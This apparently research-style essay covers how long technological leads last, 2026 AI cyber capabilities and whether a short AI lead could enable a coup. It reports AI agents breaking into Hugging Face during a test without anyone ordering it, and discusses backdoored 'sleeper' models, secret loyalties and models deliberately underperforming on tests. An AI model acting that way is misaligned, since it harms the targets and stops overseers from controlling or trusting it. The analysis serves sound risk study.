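The right-hand side is the expected future loss from using the tool today. V itself depends on how often the holder uses the tool, so Axelrod and Iliev calculate it for every possible policy and pick the best one. If the holder uses the tool in a share q of all years, with average stakes of G in those years, then

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + q·w(P − S)].

In the main example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. Using the tool halves its chance of surviving the year, so if P is 0.9, S is 0.45. The best policy then gives a V of 6.52, and the threshold is 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.52, or 2.64. With stakes of 2, using the tool is worth 4.64 and waiting is worth 5.28, so the holder waits. With stakes of 3, using it is worth 5.64, so the holder uses it.

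Now suppose that P is only 0.1 and S is 0.05. V falls to 3.66 and the threshold to 0.16. Even with the lowest possible stakes, using the tool is worth 1.16 and waiting is worth 0.33. The inequality and the best policies in Axelrod and Iliev's tables agree in both cases, and in two further cases where P is 0.8 and only the stealth differs:

| Persistence P | Stealth S | Value V | Threshold w(P − S)V | Best policy |
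|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 6.52 | 2.64 | Use at stakes of 3 or more |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.66 | 0.16 | Always use |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.29 | 2.70 | Use at stakes of 3 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.50 | 0 | Always use |

An owner who expects to lose a tool soon will use it for smaller gains, so the dispute over how long zero-days last affects how patient their holders should be. Ablon and Bogart's figures give a persistence of 0.94 based on the yearly rate of rediscovery, or about 0.87 based on the average life, assuming the same risk every year. With either number, the holder in the die example should wait for stakes of at least 3. Brown's one-year average gives a persistence of about 0.37, so the holder should use the tool at once.

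Waiting makes more sense when the stakes are occasionally very high. If the six sides of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder with a persistence of 0.9 should wait for at least 16, which comes up in one year out of three. The holder with a persistence of 0.1 should still act immediately.

Axelrod and Iliev also considered what happens when more people search for flaws. Others become more likely to find the same exploit, so its persistence falls and its holder uses it sooner.

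### Two uses, one of them premature

Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fits the model well. The attack, which reporters attribute to the United States and Israel, relied on four zero-days, and losing any of them could have ruined it, so it probably had low persistence. Its designers made it very stealthy, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a bomb. All of this favoured using it early. The worm disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, and Axelrod and Iliev put the resulting delay at about six months.

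China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010 is an example of poor timing. Rare earths are essential for electronics, and China controlled 97% of world exports. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China halted shipments, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China could have kept its dominant position for years if it hadn't used it, but the obvious cutoff warned everyone who depended on its exports. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited until something more important was at stake.

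They made these judgements after the event, with rough guesses for P and S, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. A government's real reasons for acting may also have had little to do with persistence.

### Weapons that need constant replacement

Military strategists had already disagreed about how states would use cyberweapons that could expire. Martin Libicki thought that states would save them for the moment of greatest need, and Andrew Krepinevich feared that they would strike early to avoid losing them. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, either can be right. Waiting is better when a weapon would last if left unused but is likely to be discovered once used, and striking early is better when it would soon expire anyway.

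In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, attributes differences in how quickly cyberweapons expire partly to the technology and partly to the attacker and the defender. He suggests that expiry may help explain why states use cyberweapons less often than they spy. This fits the model, because a spy who goes unnoticed can return, whereas a company whose computers are wiped knows at once that somebody broke in.

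Smeets also argues that expiry benefits great powers. One plausible reason is that they can pay for replacements, so they don't need any single exploit to last. RAND estimated that an American programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyberweapons in working order, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how long the underlying flaws will survive or how complex the weapons will have to be. Lohn considers a similar claim by earlier scholars, that states can rapidly regenerate cyber capabilities. If they can, they lose less than V when they lose an exploit, so using one is worthwhile at lower stakes than the inequality suggests.

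Obtaining an exploit is also only a small part of carrying out a destructive attack. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets explained that Stuxnet's creators mapped the Iranian plant and rebuilt part of it to test their code, which required nuclear scientists as well as hackers. Such an operation therefore takes much longer to prepare than the 22 days that Ablon and Bogart found for writing an exploit.

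### What carries over to AI leads

An AI lead expires too, and usually much sooner than RAND's average zero-day. Suppose that a leader's lead lasts four months and that good opportunities to use it come about once a year. By next year, the lead will be gone whether or not the leader has used it. P and S are then both zero, and so is the threshold. Waiting preserves nothing. (If opportunities come every month, some patience makes sense again.)

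This complicates Sacks and Graylin's argument. They are right that diffusion makes a lead less valuable. In the model, the tool with a persistence of 0.1 is worth little more than half as much as the one with 0.9. But the owner of the less persistent tool uses it at the first opportunity, however small the gain. Rapid diffusion could therefore reduce the power gained from each lead while increasing the number of attempts to exploit one.

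Whether anyone makes such an attempt also depends on the cost of acting, including retaliation or prison. Axelrod and Iliev count losses as part of the stakes. If one writes the expected cost separately as c, the leader should act when

s > c + w(P − S)V.

Faster diffusion reduces only the value of waiting to use a lead. A government that expects nuclear retaliation will still hold back, even if its lead will soon expire. But a company that can quietly use a better model to influence a regulator may expect almost no penalty, so a short lead gives it a reason to hurry.

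Secrecy prolongs both kinds of advantage. Stuxnet made its damage look like ordinary equipment failure, and Smeets says some Iranian scientists lost their jobs because their superiors blamed them. He points out that the same trick would be much harder now, since Iran would immediately suspect a cyberattack if its centrifuges failed again. The first person to use a new AI capability might similarly benefit from surprise. A ministry that has never seen AI forge convincing internal documents will probably look for a human culprit first.

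Defenders can also remain exposed long after a flaw becomes public. Many users take more than a month to install a software patch, even though it is ready to use and often free. A follower that gets an AI model as good as the leader's still has to build it into its work, so the delay before it is safe is likely to be longer than for most software flaws. Damage from the leader's exclusive period may last longer still, just as an intruder can remain in a system after it is patched.

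### Where the comparison fails

RAND's low rate of rediscovery for software flaws does not apply to AI companies. Software contains so many flaws that two people searching it rarely find the same one. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which researchers reported more than 1,200 serious flaws over three years, and only 3–5% were found independently a second time. AI companies, by contrast, are all trying to build the same few abilities, so competitors normally match a new one within months.

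An AI lead is also more general than an exploit, which works against particular software and can become useless everywhere after a single patch. A better model can write code, plan a political campaign, analyse intercepted messages or find new software flaws, so no one patch can end its usefulness. But this generality has limits. Smeets stresses that attackers who want to damage a power grid must understand how that specific grid operates as well as how grids work in general. A better model may supply much of the general engineering knowledge, but somebody still has to obtain the plans of the target grid.

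Using a model doesn't make it less capable, so S is nearly equal to P, as in the last row of the table. The best policy is then to use the lead continuously, as AI companies do commercially. The same applies to quiet abuses, such as reading a rival's communications, as long as nobody notices. Specific methods can still stop working. For example, a bank that recognises a certain kind of AI-written fraud can block it, even though the model behind the fraud is unchanged.

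The most important difference from an exploit is that an AI lead can help produce the next lead, so a company might stay ahead for years through a series of short leads. It could lose its position at the front by openly grabbing for power, since a government could seize its data centres and its customers could leave. That position resembles China's hold on rare earths before 2010, in that it lasts if the company does nothing alarming but could end after one conspicuous use. The company therefore has good reason to wait until the stakes are very high before using it.

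Axelrod and Iliev warn potential victims not to judge their vulnerability by what attackers do when little is at stake, because an attacker may be saving its best tools for a crisis. Similarly, several years of good behaviour by a company with a steady lead would reveal little about what it would do in a war or a disputed election. The company could also suddenly stop being patient if it learned that a competitor was about to overtake it, because it would expect to lose its position whatever it did and would have less to gain by waiting.

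## What happened to the AI cyber leads of 2026?

During 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI had a model that could break into computer networks better than any model competitors had shown publicly. That skill is more directly useful for gaining or keeping power than writing or translation, because governments, armies and newspapers keep their secrets on networks that an intruder could read or shut down. For both leads, public records show who could use the model, how soon a competitor matched it and what the leading company did in the meantime.

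### From Mythos to Astra

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that run or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. This let them look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

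Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this test lasted a few weeks at most. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. That is a tie with so few attempts. Anthropic soon moved ahead again. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system.

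In a joint warning on 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected the hacking abilities of restricted frontier models to become broadly available within the year, CyberScoop reported. The warning followed a State Department decision to put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model, according to The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*.

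In September, OpenAI rated its unreleased GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber under its Preparedness Framework, which grades models' dangerous abilities. It had rated its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level lower. OpenAI explained in August that a model reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this definition.

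OpenAI then released Astra much more widely than Anthropic had released Mythos Preview. A limited set of organisations got access first, and OpenAI promised it to all paying ChatGPT customers within days. To prevent misuse, OpenAI relied on the model to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky.

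When a company sells a model with safeguards, the product spreads much faster than the dangerous capability. Astra would usually refuse to help a customer with an attack, while OpenAI kept a version without those limits and could let testers use it. OpenAI's lead in cyberattack capability therefore continued after it released Astra, and will last until somebody else has an equally capable model without the safeguards.

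### AISI's hardest network

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier practice networks, it contains no deliberately planted route to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no model publicly released in 2026 to finish it.

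On 1 December, AISI reported that two had. It gave each model the objective and nothing else.

| Model | Released | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that both Astra models tested their own hypotheses and built tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with the model having any true success rate above about 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

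GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time and GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, succeeded every time, although the two models were close on separate skills. The security company Irregular tested both in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network-attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On finding and exploiting flaws, the averages were 85% and 100%. A rival with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would have seemed only slightly behind on these tests, yet it would have failed Zero Energy every time. This threshold effect makes long chains of steps very sensitive to a small lead.

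The median time also fell by a factor of 2.8, and the median cost by a factor of 2.6, in the roughly ten weeks between the two Astra releases. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Carrying out an attack that resembles this test uses very little of a lead that lasts months. The rest of the exploitation time goes to what the attacker has to do before and after the attack.

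The public learned about this capability only when AISI published its result, 89 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The reported runs cover only OpenAI's models, so they do not show whether Anthropic or Google had a model that could do the same.

### AISI's caveats

AISI attached many qualifications to the result. Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

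- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public versions.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them.
- A Windows feature that protects login credentials was off, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- The software lacked the security updates issued since September.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. AISI had meant them to work their way in.

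To succeed, a model also needed only to recover one administrator's password credential. It did not have to steal research, stay hidden or do any damage. The network was small and entirely on the fictional company's own premises, with no real users, cloud services or accumulated old equipment. AISI considers such a network unusual today because most organisations use cloud services. Real networks might be easier to attack in some ways, since neglected old machines are often the easiest way in.

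AISI also gave reasons why the result may understate what the models can do. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve its performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as believing that the models' abilities probably exceed what it has published. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran every test with the internet off.

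The lack of defenders matters most for the question of power, because anyone who wants to keep control of a ministry's network has to avoid its security staff or act before they can react. Zero Energy did not test that. Irregular's figures suggest that progress in evading detection was slower, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% on its challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating, unless Irregular meant something stricter by "hardened" than OpenAI did. AISI's result supports the rating but is not conclusive, because one protection was off and nobody was watching for attacks.

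### What the NCSC told organisations to do

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. Citing AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to six months, he expected them to reach Astra's level during 2027.

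He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security's summary, he also advised them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates within hours, monitor continuously, and replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can update. Until they replace or disconnect those old systems, they should assume that intruders may already be inside them. He also recommended stronger logins, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack.

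Little of this advice is new, and many organisations have ignored it for years. Haigh wants updates installed within hours, but many users have taken more than a month. An organisation that stays that slow will be vulnerable to a leader's model, then to a rival company's, and then to an open-weight one. For such an organisation, the exclusive period hardly depends on the lag between laboratories.

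### The encryption scare

In late November, Anthropic's unreleased models also produced a lead in mathematics. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve without a key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, would break RSA, a common encryption method, so standards bodies have approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grid-like structures in many dimensions.

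Cryptographers learned after a workshop at MIT in mid-November that Anthropic had a result about lattices, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). On the last weekend of November, a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group appeared online with a placeholder for a "forthcoming statement". People speculated that an AI company had found a way to break encryption in general, and one rumour was that AI had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA.

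Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, after sharing drafts with outside cryptographers and the American government. The main result is a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At realistic key lengths it is far slower than existing methods, as Anthropic explained in a post that ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces. Researchers told NPR that running the attack would take a machine with more atoms than the observable universe. The result does not apply to RSA.

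Experts disagreed about what the result means for the future. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, saw no cause for panic. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas worried that technology might eventually exploit the weakness, given how quickly AI is producing new mathematics. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both standards rely on, while the other three papers raised its confidence in a less structured kind.

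NPR called the fears of a general breakthrough unfounded, which was right as far as the four papers go. Then on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in a joint statement that AI developers had reported "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some of the encryption now in use, but said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the affected systems, and they expected criminals and hostile states to obtain similar AI capabilities in time, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

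The security researcher Christopher Soghoian distinguishes these private disclosures from the published lattice papers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he writes that the people who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, published a single statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed his company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal".

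Experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). No public evidence therefore supports the RSA rumour, although outsiders cannot check it against secret findings.

### Attacks on governments

Very little is known about the role of frontier models in attacks on governments late in the year. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, were down for days after "an AI-powered hack". The article names neither the attacker nor the model. The attacker might have got round the safeguards on a leading model, but the description would fit an open-weight model, or an experienced criminal with a modest AI tool, equally well. Arab News mentions a wider "spate of cyberattacks" but does not attribute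 them to AI.

There is better evidence for an attack that no person ordered. In July, during a test of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. The attack gave OpenAI no political advantage, but it shows that a company's AI systems can use their capabilities in ways that nobody there chose, so a record of what its managers did would not fully show how its lead was used.

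### What the leaders did with their leads

Both companies used their leads mainly to sell products and to help defenders. The restrictions were in their commercial interest too, because a company blamed for a wave of intrusions would lose customers and invite regulation.

Even the cautious approach gave Anthropic a new kind of influence, because it decided which organisations could check their systems with Mythos Preview and which would have to wait. No law set the criteria, and organisations left out had no obvious way to appeal. The four partners named above are all American. A foreign government that wanted the same protection for its tax office would have depended on the goodwill of an American company and, after the export controls that The American Conservative reported, perhaps on the US government's permission.

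The American government also tried to make American companies' lead last longer. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused AI companies based in China of large-scale campaigns to distil American models. Stopping such copying would give defenders more time before hostile groups had equally good tools, and it would also prolong the advantage of whoever controls the leading models.

The private encryption findings sharpen this trade-off. thezvi, a weekly newsletter on AI, argued that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead. If several states had found the same weaknesses at once, nobody could have warned the affected organisations in advance. But the NSA now knows about the weaknesses, and it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers regard the agency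 as a malicious actor, even though it has been the most useful source of technical information in this episode.

A short lead is also more useful against encryption than against network security, because better encryption protects future messages but not those already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere doing so. A state that could decrypt its archive for only two months could still learn who had been informing on it for the past ten years. Nobody has shown that the 2026 discoveries allow this, and the agencies' assurance suggests that they don't allow it on a large scale.

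### How much the head start was worth

Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for a few weeks before GPT-5.5 matched it on AISI's range. Their advantage over criminals lasted longer because OpenAI's safeguards made GPT-5.5 harder to misuse and open-weight models were months behind. In a few months, a large software company can search its code and fix many flaws, but most of the benefit comes later, when users install the fixes.

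Replacing encryption takes years. A 2026 executive order moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The NCSC's timetable gives large British organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Equipment with encryption built into the hardware may need replacing altogether. If defenders learned of a practical break a few months early, they could finish only a small part of this work in time.

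Defenders need resources as well as warning. A security executive told The Free Press Journal that operators of critical infrastructure and organisations with little money may struggle to move fast enough. In *After Mythos*, the think tank IAPS expects defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments give them sustained support. The organisations most likely to get early access, such as Apple and Google, already have some of the best security teams in the world. A local newspaper or a provincial court has to wait for its suppliers to update their products and for someone to find time to install the updates.

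### Why the lack of a power grab tells us little

No company or government is publicly known to have used an AI cyber lead to seize power in 2026, and competitors caught up within weeks. Sacks would expect both, but neither tests his argument that rivals with similar models would defeat an attempt to seize power, because nobody made one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI showed any sign of wanting to attack a state.

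Three leads are also too few to estimate the rate of a rare event. If Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and the private encryption findings count as one lead each, and holders try to seize power in 5% of such cases, there is an 86% chance of seeing no attempt in all three. If the rate is only 0.5%, the chance is 98.5%. After three leads without an attempt, someone who began the year thinking these two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 47%.

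Quiet uses could have gone unnoticed by outsiders. Mandiant found that victims of espionage take a median of 122 days to notice an intruder. At that pace, an intrusion begun on 3 September, the day OpenAI started releasing Astra, would come to light on about 3 January 2027. A company that used a private model to read a regulator's email might leave even less trace. The absence of a scandal by early December is therefore much better evidence that nobody used a lead conspicuously, such as to shut down a ministry, than that nobody used one to spy.

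Anthropic and OpenAI's restraint is limited evidence of how other holders of such a lead would behave. Both companies had customers to lose, many employees who might object, and no police or soldiers to help them keep anything they took. A security service with an equally good model would have had far more use for access to the political opposition's network and less to fear from the regulator.

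## Could a short lead be enough to take over a state from within?

A security service that reads the opposition's messages still has to use what it learns to take control of the state. Attempts to seize states before AI suggest how long a takeover takes and who stops it.

### Coups without AI

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a widely used dataset. A coup attempt occurs when soldiers or other state insiders openly and illegally try to remove the chief executive, and it succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts in the dataset, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes* uses a later version with 491 attempts and almost exactly the same success rate.

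Success rates have varied widely around that average. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, but Pew Research Center (2017) found that only a quarter of the 24 attempts between 2010 and November 2017 did. Most plotters also chose weak targets. Timoneda notes that nearly three-quarters of attempts take place in dictatorships, and Powell and Thyne found only 12 in Europe in six decades, four of them successful. A coup in a rich democracy would therefore probably have less than even odds of success.

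Failed coups tend to collapse quickly. The plotters who deposed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had lost by the night of the attempt. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach describes a 1936 rising by junior officers in Tokyo that the army took three days to defeat only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the city centre. Carrying out a coup therefore takes hours or days, as in the well-prepared plot.

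The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, explains why the result comes so fast. He argues that most officers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each one tries to guess what the others will do and does the same. Earlier writers had treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with. Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants, many of them in Ghana.

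Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. They seize the main broadcaster and announce that they have already won. Or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much persuading this takes. Suppose an officer who joins a failed coup loses 10 (prison), and one who stays loyal to a government that falls loses 2 (a career). If the officer thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining costs 10(1 − p) on average and staying loyal costs 2p. Joining is the better choice only if

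10(1 − p) < 2p, or p > 83%.

Hardly any officer would start out that confident. But every visible defection raises the others' estimates, so a small group can win by persuading the rest that most of the army has already switched sides. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the army could be enough, even if most soldiers prefer the government, because they don't know how many of their colleagues feel the same way.

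Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates the influence of soldiers' existing beliefs. In Tokyo, some undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to crush them. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that in one of those cases, loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters occupied a major television station, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded their tanks. A bluff can work on soldiers who are unsure what others will do, but it is much less effective against people who have a firm reason to refuse and a way to say so.

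### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and troops moved on the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it, so at least 151 of them had to reach the chamber. Some climbed the fence, and staff barricaded doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way at about 4:30 a.m. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited citizens who had resisted and the passive behaviour of soldiers and police.

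Political scientists call this a self-coup, an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to take more power. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so their success rate does not apply to Yoon's attempt. The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup* calls the failure of that attempt a notable exception to a growing trend. A third of self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1946 happened in the past decade.

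The Assembly acted within two and a half hours, without using AI. No follower could have trained, bought or installed anything in that time. The vote was unanimous, but only 39 more members got in than were needed. A plotter with better AI than everyone else might have kept 40 away by forging messages that the session was cancelled, shutting down phones, or tracking members' cars for the police. That might not have saved Yoon, since the soldiers were reluctant and the members could have tried again in the morning. But a plotter who uses a capability for one night needs exclusive access to it only for that night.

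### What AI could change

The most detailed study of AI's effect on coups is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and they stress that the systems available when they published were far less capable. They identify three risk factors.

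**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If machines replace those people, one person may be able to command the whole workforce. Forethought does not expect this to happen automatically, since there would be pressure to make military AI obey the law, but it describes a plausible route. A government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The risk of prison, which keeps the threshold high in the officer's calculation above, does not apply to a machine.

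**Secret loyalties.** Developers might train an AI system to behave normally while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to do this. Once the company's AI does most of its research, the chief executive could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same to its successors until one of them was running military equipment. In an early experiment that Forethought cites, Hubinger and colleagues trained models in 2024 to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The behavior is similar to a secret loyalty but much simpler than flexibly pursuing an owner's interests. Forethought thought that in 2025 it would be very difficult to put a real secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

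**Exclusive access** to capabilities that help with a coup is the factor that depends most directly on a lead, and it makes the other two worse. Davidson expected a head of state to use it to get advice on deploying loyal systems. It could also let a chief executive hide a loyalty in an AI system where nobody else's tools can find it.

### Access between companies

Forethought gives three reasons to expect fewer frontier developers. The cost of training frontier models was rising about 2.5-fold a year. The first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the others, though how far depends on the speed of AI progress. And a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons, which Forethought thinks could create a lead of many years. A leader could then extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging their training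 runs.

Forethought also lists forces that work against a long lead. The number of groups training very expensive models had grown from four before 2020 to more than twenty since. The computing power needed to match a given standard was falling threefold each year, and Forethought expected less well-funded developers to catch up one or two years after the frontier. The gap turned out to be shorter. Open-weight models in 2026 trailed the frontier by roughly three to seven months, and in May the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level. On this evidence, a government merger is a more realistic route to a long lead than rising costs.

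A company whose products are level with its competitors' can still have an exclusive capability in an internal model. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but had not released it when Forethought's report came out the following April. Forethought expects companies to hold back military research and advanced hacking capabilities for even longer, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview fits that prediction. Competitors may privately have the same capability, but courts and parliaments will not have access to it.

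### Access inside one company

Many employees at AI companies now have access to models with few safeguards because they need them for their work. Forethought expects companies to limit this access to fewer people as models become more dangerous. But a chief executive could insist on an exemption in the name of productivity, or a head of state in the name of national security, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

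An executive who decides how a company divides up its chips can also get far better answers than an engineer who uses the same model with little computing time. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored about 20% on a mathematics competition when given little computing time and about 80% when given much more.

Automating AI research would also remove potential witnesses. Today, anyone who wants to misuse a company's best model has to work alongside the researchers who train it, and any of them might report the misuse. If AI systems take over that work, a few executives could direct all of it. They could also conceal how good their models are, especially if a model with a hidden loyalty deliberately did badly on tests. When Forethought published its report, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

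Competition limits this kind of lead less than one might expect. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its rivals and only the chief executive can use its newest model. The board could buy a rival's product and be just two months behind. But that product would come with safeguards that the chief executive's model might lack. The board would also have no record of what the chief executive had asked the newest model to do, and a board usually needs that record more than a better model.

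### The followers at home

In a domestic takeover, the lead that matters is the plotters' lead over the people who can refuse, investigate or overrule them. The last column of the table assumes that these people can get an open-weight model three months behind the leading model. The times are rough judgements, except the legislature's, which is based on what happened in Seoul.

| Follower | How it can stop a takeover | How fast it can act | What the open-weight model adds |
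|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Votes to end emergency powers, or removes the leader | Hours, if members can meet | Almost nothing overnight, but help with reading contracts and bills over months |
| Courts | Declare orders illegal | Days to months | Faster analysis, but no way to enforce a ruling |
| Army and police | Refuse orders or arrest plotters | Minutes to days | A way to spot forged orders, if they installed it beforehand |
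| Rival AI companies | Find hidden loyalties and equip the other three | Weeks to months | Little, since they have better models already; they need access to the suspect one |

None of the first three bodies can use a new model on the day it comes out. A parliament that takes a year to install new software stays exposed for the lag plus that year, like the hospital network that needs a year to build a model into its security. Cutting the lag from three months to one shortens the parliament's exposure only from 15 months to 13, and it would gain far more by buying its software faster.

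This weakens Sacks's argument as applied to domestic politics. Quick diffusion makes it hard for one company to dominate the others, but it does little to protect a legislature on the night of a coup. Legislatures have mostly relied on the plotters needing other people's help.

### Plots still need people

A short lead does not remove that need, because Forethought's first two risk factors matter most once AI is running inside armies and governments. Armed forces buy slowly. The United States chose the maker of its F-35 fighter in 2001 and first declared the aircraft ready for combat in 2015. War can speed this up, as in Ukraine, which made a few thousand small drones in 2022 and well over a million in 2024. But people fly nearly all of those drones, and any pilot can refuse an order to attack parliament. A plotter needs machines that replace soldiers, and a government that started buying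 them today would still be taking deliveries long after a lead of a few months had ended.

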